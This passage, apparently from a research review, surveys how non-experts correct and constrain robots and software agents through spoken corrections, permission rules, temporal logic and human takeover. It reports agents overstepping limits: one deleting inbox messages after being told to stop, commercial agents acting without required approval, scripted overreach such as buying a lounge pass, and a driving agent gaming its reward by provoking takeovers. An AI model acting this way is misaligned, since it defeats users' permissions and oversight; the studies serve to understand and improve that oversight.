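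Six volunteers who had never used RoboPrompt also tried it. After a five-minute introduction, each made five attempts at putting bread in the toaster with π0.5. They made about as much progress as experienced users and far more than the robot did alone, but they intervened more often than the experienced users, who had learned to anticipate the policy's failures. The volunteers may have had experience in robotics or machine learning, and the study measured progress and interventions but did not measure harm.

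Unlike Gökmen and colleagues' steering directions, a draft can introduce a movement that the policy would never make. This is deliberate, because a stuck robot may need such a movement. The policy therefore has the least influence just after a person draws something, when a careless line would also do the most damage.

### Why the right words may not work

A person can describe the task clearly and still get the wrong behaviour. *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* gives two main reasons. The model may ignore the wording, or it may not have learned the skill, as when someone asks a robot that can only pick up and place things to pour from a cup. Even when the model has learned the skill, two instructions with the same meaning can produce very different movements.

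That work addresses this by having a language model find the wording. The model starts from descriptions of videos of the robot, writes 16 variations of the whole sequence of instructions, tries them on the robot and learns from the most successful. The trial and error was necessary. With a version trained only on the descriptions, the robot succeeded more often in the training scenes but less often in new ones, so an accurate description of a movement isn't always a good instruction for it.

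The rewritten instructions could still make things worse in unfamiliar scenes. The researchers trained a second predictor to score how much the rewriting would help, and allowed it only when the score reached a threshold q. They set q using test cases where rewriting was known to hurt, so that

P(score ≥ q, given that rewriting would hurt) ≤ α

With α at 10 per cent, the system went ahead in 9.3 per cent of the harmful cases in simulation, compared with 38.9 per cent when it used an uncalibrated threshold of zero. On a real arm, calibration cut the rate from 61.1 to 2.2 per cent. It only slightly reduced how often the system helped in simulated cases where rewriting was useful, from 70.2 to 67.8 per cent. "Harmful" here means less likely to finish the task. Refusing only returns the robot to its original instruction, which may be unsafe for other reasons.

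In *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) gave two robot models 74 household instructions in simulation that neither had trained on. One model failed at least once on 73 of them and the other on 60. A single annotator assigned each failed instruction to one of four failure types.

| Type of failure | Example | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task misunderstanding | Takes the bowl in the middle of the image, not the middle of the row | 47% | 50% |
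| Perception failure | Takes the can when asked for the milk | 25% | 22% |
| Execution misalignment | Reaches the right object but grasps a little too high | 23% | 22% |
| Multi-step planning | Finishes one step and abandons the next | 5% | 7% |

They then tried to correct the third type, execution misalignment, with one sentence that a person writes after watching a failure. A language model converts the sentence into a direction, a rough size and a time window. For example, "Move down more in 1 to 2 seconds" becomes a downward push of 0.5 to 0.8 times the controller's largest step, which fades in and out within that second. The software adds this push to the frozen policy's actions and replays it in later attempts at the same task.

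After the researchers moved the base of a real arm, the corrections raised its success from 10 to 30 out of 30 in each of two pick-and-place tests, and from 2 to 24 out of 30 with a new object. Success at folding a shirt and stacking boxes stayed at 0 out of 30, as expected, because the robot lost track of the plan in those tasks and a push could not restore it. In simulation, the corrections recovered 65 of 139 failures on tasks from the training set and 33 of 328 on new ones. The researchers did not compare the corrections with simply trying again, so some of these recoveries may be due to chance.

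The simulation also retried only failed attempts, which hides any harm to the successful ones. Kwon and colleagues express the true gain as

gain = p × r − (1 − p) × b

where p is the robot's failure rate without the correction, r is the share of failures that the correction rescues and b is the share of successes that it ruins. They checked this for one task, putting a mug in a microwave. The robot had failed 9 times in 50. Replaying the correction every time rescued 5 of those failures but ruined 8 of the 41 successes, so the success rate would have fallen from 82 to 76 per cent. A standing correction is only worth having if the robot makes much the same mistake every time.

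The researchers wrote all the sentences themselves, so these results show what people who know the robot well can do. A vision-language model that watched the same videos recovered none of the failures in up to ten attempts, apparently because it got the size and timing of the error wrong, as an ordinary user might too.

The one-sentence correction is also limited because it can only push the gripper and cannot express "the other bowl". With a model like Chen and colleagues', a person could click on the right bowl. Misunderstandings and perception failures made up 72 per cent of failing instructions for both models, so pointing might correct many of the failures that a push cannot, although Kwon and colleagues did not test this.

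### What non-experts achieved

Three studies tested other methods with people who had less technical experience. They measured how well the agent learned or performed and what people thought of it, but none counted accidents.

Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, let people correct a simulated car by steering and speaking at the same time. The car plans its route by weighing up features such as its distance from traffic cones, puddles and other cars. A swerve away from a cone is ambiguous, because it might also mean that the driver wants a different lane. A language model therefore works out which features the words refer to and proposes a change μ to each weight. The update for each feature is

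new weight = old weight + (σ² × ΔΦ + μ) / (Λσ² + 1)

ΔΦ is how much the person's steering changed that feature. σ² is small when the language model is confident, and Λ is large when the words don't concern the feature. If someone clearly says "stay away from the cones", σ² is close to zero and the cone weight changes by about μ. If they say something vague, σ² is large and the change is roughly ΔΦ/Λ, so it depends mainly on the steering. The correction then influences all later driving, which makes it a high-level command even though it begins with the person turning the wheel.

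Abi Nader and colleagues had 15 participants watch a driving style and then teach it to the car by correcting it. They call the participants non-experts, but don't specify whether they mean in driving or in machine learning. Combining words and steering brought the car's weights closer to the target than either did alone. Participants ranked the combination highest and found it more understandable and collaborative than steering alone, but not significantly easier to use or more predictable. The target style gave high priority to avoiding cones and cars, so closer weights probably mean safer driving. But the study did not count collisions to check this, and the average error could be small even if the weight for avoiding cones was badly wrong.

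In an earlier pilot with 12 expert users and a robot arm, words alone had worked about as well as words and steering together. The non-experts, by contrast, said things like "move to the right lane", which doesn't correspond to any single feature, and one said "stay away" while steering towards the obstacle. The tasks also differed, so expertise may not fully explain the difference, but a designer who had tested only experts could easily have concluded that voice commands were enough.

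In *Online Behavior Modification for Expressive User Control of RL-Trained Robots* (Sheidlower, Murdock and colleagues, 2024), people used two sliders to control how a robot arm painted while it traced a heart or a house by itself. One slider set the brush's height and the other its angle. Their method, ACORD, trains the policy with the slider settings as extra inputs. A second network predicts the settings from the robot's behaviour, and the robot earns more reward when the prediction is close, so each slider has to visibly affect the behaviour. The robot also loses reward whenever it stops making progress.

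Of the 23 people in the analysis, 82 per cent agreed that the sliders gave them control, compared with 73 per cent for a joystick with automatic assistance and 30 per cent for a choice of six preset styles. Most (83 per cent) preferred the sliders to the presets, but the group had no clear preference between the sliders and the joystick. The presets traced the shape most consistently, followed by the sliders. Sheidlower and colleagues describe the participants as non-experts, and the participants' average programming skill was 2.9 on a scale from 0 to 10. However, 11 of the 24 people recruited had interacted with robots before, and three of those had significant expertise.

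A bad brushstroke is a mild failure. The closest result to a safety test came from a simulated walking robot, with no users involved. It avoided crashing about 94 per cent of the time as the researchers varied its speed and posture settings. Sheidlower and colleagues warn that training a robot to avoid failure may not be enough where safety is critical. Some participants also disliked looking back and forth between the sliders and the robot, which would matter more if the robot were using a dangerous tool such as a knife.

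The participants in *InterPReT* (Zhu, Oh and Simmons, 2026) were closer to the general public in one respect, as 29 of the 34 had little or no experience of developing AI. They taught a car to drive in a racing game. Half gave only demonstrations, while the other half could also give instructions such as "never leave the road". A language model turned the instructions into a small program that determined which information the policy used and how, and the demonstrations set the program's parameters. This method creates a new policy rather than steering a frozen one, but the instructions work as high-level commands.

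On the training track, both groups' cars averaged about 50 on the study's speed measure, but the group that gave instructions used 44 per cent less demonstration data. That group's cars also scored about 8 points higher on unfamiliar tracks and 11 points higher when the researchers added random errors to the controls. The study measured speed by how much of the track a car covered in a given time, so leaving the road lowers the score only indirectly. Zhu and colleagues also excluded one participant whose car scored 7.3, worse than a car that only steered left. Excluding that participant is reasonable when comparing averages, but a safety study would have to include them, because the worst policies are the most likely to hurt someone.

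Instructions did not override what people showed the car. If someone said "go fast" while driving slowly, the car learned that "fast" meant that slow speed. An instruction like "keep well back" could go wrong in the same way if the person giving it tends to drive too close.

### Can people foresee what a command will do?

The people who taught the racing car also rated how well they expected it to drive on unfamiliar tracks. Those who had given instructions had seen a plain-English summary of the car's strategy, and their cars did perform better, but they were not significantly more optimistic than those who had given none. With 17 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest difference in expectations, but there is little sign that the summary helped people predict how well the car would drive.

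Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, directly tested how well people could predict a robot's behavior. Thirty-nine people aged 21 to 77, recruited online through Prolific, learned how two simple robots behaved on small grids. One was a taxi that delivered a package and was penalized for crossing mud. The other could pick up a skateboard to reduce the penalty for its later moves. Participants watched the robots take their best routes, predicted routes on new grids and saw the right answer when they were wrong. Some also had to explain their predictions, while others had to find and correct the mistake in a wrong route. Everyone then took a final test, and 30 people took another about a day later.

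None of Narayan's six hypotheses about these teaching methods held up. Groups that wrote explanations improved slightly between the two tests while the others got slightly worse, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The choice of robot mattered much more. People predicted the skateboard robot's routes significantly worse than the taxi's, probably because its trade-offs were more finely balanced. A robot faces this kind of trade-off when it can save time by carrying a knife past someone, and an observer needs to be able to predict its choice.

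These robots should have been easy to predict, because they moved on grids of 12 and 30 squares and always took the best route according to a fixed list of costs. Participants couldn't rely on common sense as they could at home, though, because Narayan replaced the mud and other features with abstract shapes. But common sense would also mislead someone who asks for "the middle bowl" without knowing that the robot will look for the middle of its camera image.

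Fifteen of the 25 people who wrote explanations mostly reasoned about the robot's cost for each move, and they predicted its routes better than most of the others. Users of a vision-language-action model get no such list of costs to work out.

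## Rules set in advance, and whether laypeople can write and check them

People can forbid a robot's worst routes without being able to predict which route it will take. A rule such as "never carry a knife past a person" applies to every route, including those nobody thought of when setting it. Standing rules therefore seem well suited to people without technical training, who would otherwise have to predict the agent's actions or watch them. But these people still have to find a rule that prevents the actions they fear without also preventing the ones they want, and software has to apply that rule to actions they may never see.

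### From a written rule to a blocked action

Suppose the owner of an email account wants a software agent never to delete anything. The agent acts by calling tools, which are operations that other programs offer, such as reading a message or emptying a folder. Once the owner has written the rule, software has to work out which tools delete things, a step called mapping. A checker between the agent and the tools then compares each call with the rule and allows it, blocks it or asks the owner.

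An agent can ignore a rule unless the checker enforces it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and continued after she told it to stop.

Mapping fails when a tool's name and description don't make its effects clear. Yan built a mapper that uses a language model to sort tools by what they can do, based on their names and descriptions, and compared the results with labels that three people had given to 120 tools. Under a simulated "never" rule for each kind of action, the mapper failed to stop 14 per cent of the tools in the forbidden category and wrongly stopped 4 per cent of the others. Asking the user about uncertain cases cut the misses to 11 per cent but raised unnecessary interruptions to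 7 per cent. Most of the misses remained because the model had classified those tools with high confidence, so the user wasn't asked about them.

Yan deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so the mapper may do better on ordinary ones. But the test left out misleading descriptions, which a malicious developer would probably write. The mapper also assesses what a tool can do rather than what a particular call will do, so it can't distinguish a harmless use of a versatile tool from a harmful one. Yan concludes that the mapper isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary by itself. A household robot has a similar problem with the rule "never pick up anything made of glass", because it has to recognise glass. A limit on grip force avoids this step, since a sensor can measure force directly.

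The checker can fail too. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed systems that let users set permissions, and tried out five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Twelve of the proposed systems enforce rules with ordinary code or by asking the user, and most of the others rely on an AI model for at least part of the enforcement.

Among the commercial agents, the Claude chatbot offered three settings for each permission: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". It sometimes created an email draft without asking, even when drafting was set to "Needs approval". Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Claude's maker, Anthropic. ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no permission settings, and it opened Gmail without the approval that the ordinary chat mode required. These faults may not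 last, since the products change quickly, but they show that a user can choose the right setting and still not get the protection it describes.

### Writing rules in temporal logic

Eleven of the 21 proposed systems define their rules formally, so that each rule has one exact meaning. For rules about what happens over time, a common choice is temporal logic. Here is a short example:

G(raining → window closed)

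G means "at every moment" and the arrow means "if … then", so the formula means that whenever it is raining, the window is closed. Other symbols include F for "at some moment, now or later", X for "at the next moment" and U for "until". Software can check a record of the home's behaviour against such a formula, or work out in advance whether a set of automatic controls could ever break it.

*AutoTap* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2019) uses the example to show what can go wrong with ordinary smart-home rules. Many people would write "if it begins to rain, then close the window". That rule does nothing if someone opens the window while it is already raining. AutoTap starts from the formula and produces two rules, one for rain that begins while the window is open and one for a window that opens during rain.

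Users don't have to see the formula. Zhang and colleagues asked 71 owners of smart devices what their homes should always or never do. About a quarter of the owners had a degree or job in computing or technology. Nearly all the answers fitted one of seven templates, such as "[event] should never happen when [state]". Users choose the event and the state from menus, and the software writes the formula. In a second study, 78 people, whom the researchers describe as novices, used either these templates or if-then rules. For all 14 behaviours tested, a larger share of people got the rule right with the templates than with if-then rules.

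Writing formulas from scratch is much harder, even for people with training. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) tested students on a university logic course and 29 researchers who had already encountered temporal logic. The students got 47 per cent of their formulas wrong and the researchers 28 per cent. Both groups did better at translating formulas into English, where the students got about 24 per cent wrong and the researchers about 15 per cent.

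The most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out "always" (G). Without it, the window formula applies only to the first moment, so the home could open the window in a storm an hour later without breaking the rule. Many students also misread "until". In temporal logic, "the knife drawer stays locked until an adult arrives" is false if no adult ever arrives, even if the drawer stays locked forever. Nine of the 11 students in the last round made this kind of mistake when translating formulas into English.

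Rules about the order or timing of events remain difficult to write even with templates. In *EnvGuard* (2023), 21 students used a template tool to write rules for homes and offices. Of the 29 rules they got wrong, 21 concerned order or timing, and these rules also took longer to write. But both students and people from industry defined formal requirements with high accuracy using *ViSpec*, a graphical tool for people without training in formal logic.

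Language models can also translate plain English into temporal logic, but *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) found that they become less accurate as the rules get more complex. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes a method that avoids translation. A person marks examples of behaviour as acceptable or not and answers questions in plain language, and the software works out the formula. The method found every target rule in its benchmark with few questions. The researchers have yet to test it with human users, whose answers may contain mistakes.

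### Judging whether a rule is enough

All these tools help people express a rule they already have in mind. That rule may still allow something terrible, and people seem to be poor at noticing when it does. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 adults to judge whether sets of rules would keep an agent safe and let it complete its task. They recruited volunteers from the general public and from research groups in formal methods, the branch of computing that uses logic to specify and check systems. They classed 13 as familiar with formal methods and 49 as unfamiliar.

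Each participant judged 30 cases from a grid-based game of capture the flag. The blue player had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding any red players, who stood still. Each case included constraints on blue's movements, written in a form of temporal logic that can include numbers and time limits. The constraints were valid only if every plan that obeyed them would win. For example, a rule that only kept blue away from red players would be invalid, because blue could obey it without ever fetching the flag. Participants could answer that the constraints were valid, that no plan could satisfy them, or that some permitted plan would lose.

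Participants got 45 per cent right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the 60 cases in the pool were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50 per cent. Participants leaned towards approval. They were more often right than wrong about valid constraints, but more often wrong than right about those that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped checking once they found one winning plan. Approving a bad rule is the more dangerous mistake because it leaves the harm possible, while rejecting a good one usually means extra work.

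Participants saw some constraints as formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. They tended to prefer the text, but the study found no reliable difference in accuracy between the three formats, so the symbols were probably not the main obstacle. Even in English, participants had to imagine every plan that the constraints allowed, including ones that no sensible player would choose.

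People who were more familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, but the correlation was modest (ρ = 0.28). The familiar group was also very confident, and just as confident when wrong as when right. An expert's check may therefore be somewhat better than a layperson's, but the expert's confidence doesn't indicate whether a particular rule is safe. The familiar group had only 13 people, so the study can't support much more than that. Siu and colleagues also note that such experts don't usually check rules by hand.

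A person setting rules at home would know the rooms and the people in them, which could make bad outcomes easier to imagine. But a home also allows far more kinds of behaviour than a small grid. Siu and colleagues suggest showing people examples of what a rule permits, or asking them to choose the valid rule from several instead of approving or rejecting a single rule. Researchers have often assumed that formal rules are easy to understand. Siu and colleagues found that none of 25 papers making this claim had tested it on people other than the authors.

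### Allow, ask or never

Permission settings for software agents are usually much simpler. The user chooses "allow", "ask" or "never" for a whole kind of action. Yan's main experiment tested how well such rules work for 113 US residents recruited online. It excluded people who worked in the software industry but did not otherwise screen for expertise. The participants were therefore non-experts in software, but they could be expected to know about email, travel and shopping.

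They supervised an agent through a scripted day that included a trip to the airport. The agent attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the task, and seven were overreach, such as reading private messages, buying a $25 lounge pass and announcing publicly that the user was travelling. Yan compared three arrangements:

- Under per-action approval, participants allowed or denied all 18 actions.
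- Under automated review, a language model had assessed each action beforehand. It let eight through and referred ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach.
- Under their own rules, participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. Five actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

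Yan assigned the actions to categories by hand, so the mapper's errors didn't affect the results.

| | Per-action approval | Automated review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Questions per participant | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

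People who set their own rules blocked the least overreach. They blocked 20 percentage points less than people using per-action approval, a statistically reliable difference (95 per cent confidence interval 8 to 32 points). The difference from automated review was not reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Most of the necessary actions went ahead in all three groups. Setting rules cut the number of questions by about 40 per cent compared with per-action approval, but it didn't reliably save time in the short session.

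The main reason is that most of the rules left the decision to the participants. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, or 81 per cent, and 16 of the 35 participants chose it for all four categories. They chose "never" 16 times and "allow" ten times. Of the 245 overreach actions they faced, "never" rules blocked 31, "allow" rules let 15 through and "ask" rules sent 199 back to the participants, who approved 133. Participants had therefore explicitly approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that ran, or 90 per cent.

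Automated review shows the same weakness. It referred every overreach action to the participants, who approved 46 per cent of them. Since it missed none, a better detector could not have improved this result. Yan had told participants that the assistant would ask when it was unsure whether an action fitted the request. But the questions described the action neutrally, without saying that it went beyond the task, so a clearer warning might have helped.

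Why people approved more overreach after setting their own rules is less clear. Some of those most likely to refuse had already chosen "never", so they weren't asked. This explains only part of the difference, because even when the automatic blocks count as refusals, 60 per cent of all overreach ran in this group, compared with 40 per cent under per-action approval. Approval fatigue, the tendency to approve requests with little thought after too many of them, doesn't fit the results, since the people who answered the most questions approved the smallest share of overreach. Perhaps people scrutinise a question less when their own rule prompted it, because they take it as a sign that the protection is working, but the experiment didn't test this. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, so they gave little sign of noticing the difference in protection.

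### Overreach or a welcome suggestion

Yan counted an action as overreach if it went beyond the assigned task, even if the user would have welcomed it. One such action was phoning the airport to confirm the flight. All 31 people whose own rules led to a question about this call approved it, as did more than 80 per cent of people in each of the other groups. Many of them probably just thought it was a good idea.

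The call doesn't explain the main result, though. With the call excluded, participants approved 61 per cent of the overreach they were asked about under their own rules, 40 per cent under automated review and 32 per cent under per-action approval. Some approvals also conflicted with what people had said earlier. Before the simulated day began, Yan asked participants how they would want an assistant to handle several kinds of action. In 56 cases, someone in the own-rules group who had answered "never" was later asked about the corresponding overreach, and in 24 of those they approved it. They may have changed their minds once they saw the details, or they may not have thought about it carefully. It isn't clear from the study which explanation is right.

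No real money or messages were at stake, which may have made people more willing to approve things. This applied to all three groups, so it is more likely to distort the absolute rates than the comparison. A more specific concern is that Yan first assigned participants at random, then recruited more people for the own-rules group alone. Before this change, the own-rules group had only 16 people, but the gap from per-action approval was 25 points, slightly larger than in the full sample, so the late recruits did not create the result. The three arrangements also differ in several ways, so the experiment compares whole designs and doesn't isolate the effect of writing one's own rules.

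### What stricter rules would have blocked

Since Yan fixed the categories in advance, it is possible to work out what "never" would have done in each one.

| Category set to "never" | Overreach blocked | Necessary actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Accessing private information | 2 | 0 |
| Spending money | 2 | 1 (booking the airport ride) |
| Sending or publishing | 2 | 3 (a dinner reply, a message to a roommate, a meeting invitation) |
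| Deleting | 1 | 2 (a promotional email, a duplicate itinerary) |

If everyone in the own-rules group had chosen "never" for private information and otherwise decided as they did, the share of overreach blocked would have risen from 39.6 to 54.3 per cent, about the same as under automated review. Choosing "never" for spending as well would have raised it to about 70 per cent, but would have stopped the agent from booking the ride to the airport. Choosing "never" in all four categories would have blocked all the overreach, but also six of the 11 necessary actions.

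Setting private information to "never" seems to block no necessary actions, but this depends on how Yan drew the categories. Yan placed one necessary action, searching the user's inbox for trip confirmations, outside all four categories, so it ran automatically. If Yan had classed the inbox as private, which would be reasonable, "never" would have stopped the agent from finding the booking. A strict default may therefore need narrower categories, such as one that separates travel confirmations from personal messages.

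It is also unclear whether people would keep a strict default. Yan's participants started with nothing selected, and 23 of the 35 chose "ask" for private information even though "never" was available. Many of them might have switched a preset "never" back to "ask". Yan suggests showing people examples of the actions a rule would cover before they choose. Users could also allow one-time exceptions, or confirm a narrower rule after repeatedly approving messages to the same recipient. These ideas address the right problem, since most participants wanted to decide case by case, but the study didn't test them.

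### Exceptions to people's own rules

People who are good at a task can also propose rules that are too strict. In *Discovery, Evaluation, and Exploration of Human Supplied Options and Constraints*, Rosalia, Tokadlı and colleagues (2015) drew on an earlier study of Pac-Man players of varying skill. They turned the players' strategies into options, and what the players said not to do into constraints, which listed moves an agent could not make in a given situation. New agents then learned the game with these options and constraints.

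The agent advised by skilled players scored higher than the one advised by less skilled players, and its score didn't differ significantly from that of an agent given the researchers' options and constraints. Even the less skilled players' advice was better than none. This suggests that knowing the task can matter more than technical training when people write rules, at least in a game where the aim is a high score.

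The skilled players had given two constraints: avoid ghosts, and stay in one quarter of the board until all its food is gone. Always obeying the second hurt the agent's performance. The researchers had noticed that the players sometimes broke their own constraints, so they let an agent break this one, occasionally at first and more freely as training went on. That agent scored higher than both the agent that always obeyed the rule and the agent that never had it, so the rule was useful but had exceptions the players hadn't mentioned.

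Ignoring the wrong constraint led to very poor scores, so an agent can't treat all human rules as advice. Rosalia and colleagues found which constraint to relax by running many games with different combinations of constraints. A household can't let a robot break each safety rule to see which ones matter, so people will more often have to notice that a rule is too strict or too loose and change it themselves.

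Only six of the 21 proposed systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed clearly let users change or revoke permissions later. The commercial agents generally did better, except for Claude Cowork, a desktop agent. Once a user gave it access to a folder in a session, the researchers found no way to withdraw that access within the app, and the session still had it when the user returned.

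## How human mistakes set the risk, and who decides when a person steps in

When a rule is too loose, the last protection is often a person who notices the danger and steps in. That person can miss the danger or respond with an unsafe action. In *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, Li, Peng and Zhou (2022) worked out how these two kinds of mistake limit safety while a driving agent learns under supervision. In their method, HACO, a human expert sits at a steering wheel, takes over when the agent seems about to do something dangerous, and then hands back control.

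### A limit on the risk of a supervised agent

At every time step the agent proposes an action, and the expert either lets it through or replaces it. The theorem uses four quantities:

- ε is the chance that the expert's own action leads to an unsafe state.
- κ is the miss rate, the chance that the expert fails to step in when the agent proposes an unsafe action.
- γ, the discount factor, is a number just below 1 that makes later steps count for less. A failure k steps from now has a weight of γ to the power k.
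- K′, the expert's "tolerance", is the size of the set of actions that the expert would let through, in the state where that set is largest.

Let C be 1 at a step whose action leads to an unsafe state and 0 at any other step. The risk of the agent and expert together is then

V = expected value of C₀ + γC₁ + γ²C₂ + …

The theorem, as printed, is

V ≤ [ε + κ + γε²K′ / (1 − γ)] / (1 − γ)

The square on ε is a slip. It appears in the last line of the proof, although the line before has a plain ε. The proof actually supports

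V ≤ [ε + κ + γεK′ / (1 − γ)] / (1 − γ)

The proof starts with the expert driving alone. A risk of at most ε at each step gives a total of at most ε + γε + γ²ε + …, which is ε / (1 − γ). Li and colleagues then add the extra risk of letting the agent act. By the performance difference lemma, a standard result, this extra risk is 1 / (1 − γ) times the average amount by which the pair's next action is riskier than the expert's would be. When the expert takes over, the difference averages zero because the action is the expert's own. When the agent's action goes through, it may be immediately unsafe, which adds at most κ. It may also lead to a state in which the expert would fail later, which adds the term with K′.

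There is a shorter argument that gives a tighter limit. In any state, a step can go wrong because an unsafe action slips past the expert, with a probability of at most κ, or because the expert takes over and does something unsafe, with a probability of at most ε. The risk at each step is therefore at most ε + κ, so

V ≤ (ε + κ) / (1 − γ)

This version doesn't need K′. It treats κ as a probability, as Li and colleagues describe it in words, although their formula measures the area of the unsafe actions that are not stopped.

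### What a 1 per cent miss rate does

HACO uses a discount factor of 0.99, so 1 / (1 − γ) is 100 and the formula multiplies each per-step error by 100. In the experiment, 30,000 steps took about 50 minutes, or a tenth of a second per step, so 100 steps are about ten seconds of driving. The table sets K′ to 1 for illustration.

| Unsafe actions by the person (ε) | Missed dangers (κ) | Short argument | Proof | Theorem as printed |
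|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1% | 1% | 2 | 101 | 3 |
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.02 | 1.01 | 0.02 |

V is a weighted count of unsafe steps, not a probability, so with this discount factor it can range from 0 to 100. But if a drive ends at the first crash, it contains at most one unsafe step, so V cannot exceed 1 whoever is supervising. If the supervisor always acts safely but misses 1 per cent of dangers, the limit on V is exactly 1, which adds no information. With a miss rate of 0.01 per cent, the limit is 0.01, which is useful.

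The slip matters most in the last row, where the printed formula gives a reassuring 0.02 but the formula the proof supports gives 1.01, which again rules nothing out. The short argument also gives 0.02, so the printed formula's figure happens to be right.

Discounting makes long drives look safer than they are. HACO's settings allow drives of up to 1,000 steps, or about 100 seconds. If the chance of a crash is 0.01 per cent at each step, the chance over a full drive is almost 10 per cent, but the discounted figure stays at 1 per cent.

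On the other hand, the limit overstates the risk from good agents, because it allows for an agent that proposes something unsafe at every step. Suppose that in any state the agent has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of proposing something unsafe, and the person misses 10 per cent of these cases. Dangerous actions then get through on at most 0.01 per cent of steps, and misses contribute only 0.01 to the limit.

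### One ceiling for every state

The theorem requires the same ε and κ to hold in every state, so the worst state determines their values. Suppose a supervisor misses every danger when low sun hides the road but catches all others. If the sun is low for 1 per cent of the drive and dangers are spread evenly, the average miss rate is 1 per cent, but the κ in the theorem is 100 per cent. The agent may also drive worse in low sun, in which case its dangerous actions will cluster when the supervisor can't catch them.

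The theorem also assumes that the supervisor always responds to the same situation in the same way. Someone who brakes for a merging van after five minutes may not notice an identical van after fifty, so a ceiling measured at the start of a shift may not hold at the end. Lack of skill mainly raises ε, and it does so in the difficult moments when people take over. A novice who handles an empty road perfectly may turn the wheel too far when a cone appears.

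Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2024), in *HAIM-DRL*, make the same two assumptions for a related driving method, state that they describe an expert, and required the expert in their experiments to fail no more than once. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) avoids this kind of training because it works well only if the expert intervenes consistently, which average drivers can't be expected to do. *BEE* (2026) points out that a correction to a robot can vary in quality even within a single action. Similarly, a driver might brake by the right amount but steer by the wrong amount, a difference that a single error rate per person doesn't capture.

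### What HACO achieved with an expert

One person supervised each training run, and the main experiment had three runs. Li and colleagues call these people experts but don't describe their experience with driving or machine learning. The supervisors took over on about 8,300 of the 30,000 steps (28 per cent), and they did so less often as training went on.

The agent supervised by an expert had about 30 collisions during training. An agent trained with the SAC algorithm and no supervision had about 2,770, and ended up about equally good at reaching its destination. Most of this 92-fold difference comes from SAC's longer training, which took a million steps. Per step, the supervised agent had just over a third as many collisions. This per-step comparison somewhat understates the expert's effect, because SAC's average includes a long period when its agent already drove fairly well.

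Li and colleagues' results show how much of the safety came from the expert. When the finished agent drove alone on new roads, it had 0.79 collisions per drive and reached its destination 83 per cent of the time. The human expert had 0.16 collisions per drive and reached the destination 98 per cent of the time. These results don't test the theorem, because the researchers did not measure ε or κ.

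### When the person decides

Gating is deciding when control, or a question, passes from the agent to a person. HACO is human-gated, meaning the person decides, as the overseers did in Saunders and colleagues' Atari experiments. A person can use everything they see, predict what other drivers will do and intervene less as the agent improves. But they have to watch throughout, and what they teach the agent depends on when they react.

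HACO's designers had to allow for late reactions. The agent receives a penalty when the expert takes over, and it learns to avoid this. With a fixed penalty for every takeover, the agent learned to stay at its starting point and not move at all. Li and colleagues attribute this to timing: the expert often took over slightly late, when the agent was already correcting itself, so the penalty fell on a good action. They therefore base the penalty on how much the two actions differ:

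penalty = 1 − cosine of the angle between the agent's action and the expert's

If the agent and the expert are both braking hard, the angle between their actions is close to zero, and so is the penalty. If the agent is accelerating while the expert brakes, the penalty approaches 2. The penalty applies only at the first step of each takeover.

Removing the penalty altogether was no better. The agent then drove straight for the edge of the road, because it had learned that this made the expert take over and produce the good driving that the method rewards. The finished agent also did worse when the expert intervened rarely and drove for longer each time, succeeding on 40 per cent of drives instead of 83 per cent. Each of these variants had only one training run, so the exact figures are uncertain.

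Other research confirms that late takeovers are common and harmful. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) had human experts supervise a simulated car in heavy traffic. Sometimes the expert reacted too slowly, or saw the car drifting and waited to see whether it would recover. Some takeovers came too late to prevent a crash. An agent trained on such takeovers learns how to avoid a tree just ahead, but not how to stay on the road in the first place.

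To measure the effect, Zhu and colleagues trained a simulated walking robot on equal amounts of prompt and late correction. A program took the expert's place because the robot is too hard for people to control. Runs ended prematurely about three times as often after late corrections as after prompt ones. In the driving tests, the experts afterwards rated how late they had been, on a four-point scale from a minor mistake to an unavoidable crash. Zhu and colleagues used these ratings to work out which earlier actions were to blame, which cut the share of motorway drives that ended in a crash or off the correct road from 85 to 50 per cent. Adding crashes from unsupervised drives to the training data cut it to 34 per cent. People can therefore make up for some of their lateness by reporting it, but this helps only later drives.

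People may also step in because of stalled progress rather than danger. The eight participants in *Q-OIL* tended to take over when the robot had made little progress for a while, and its action at that moment was, on average, hardly worse than its actions at other times. Someone who watches for stalled progress will be slow to stop a robot that is moving quickly towards the wrong thing. However, nothing dangerous could happen in these simulated tasks, and people might react sooner to an obvious hazard.

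Taking over can itself cause problems. *ROVE* (2026) cites work on dexterous robots in which a mismatch at the moment of takeover made the hand jump and left the robot performing worse. A takeover that feels like a small tug on the wheel to a driver may be much harder with a robot that has dozens of joints.

### When the system asks

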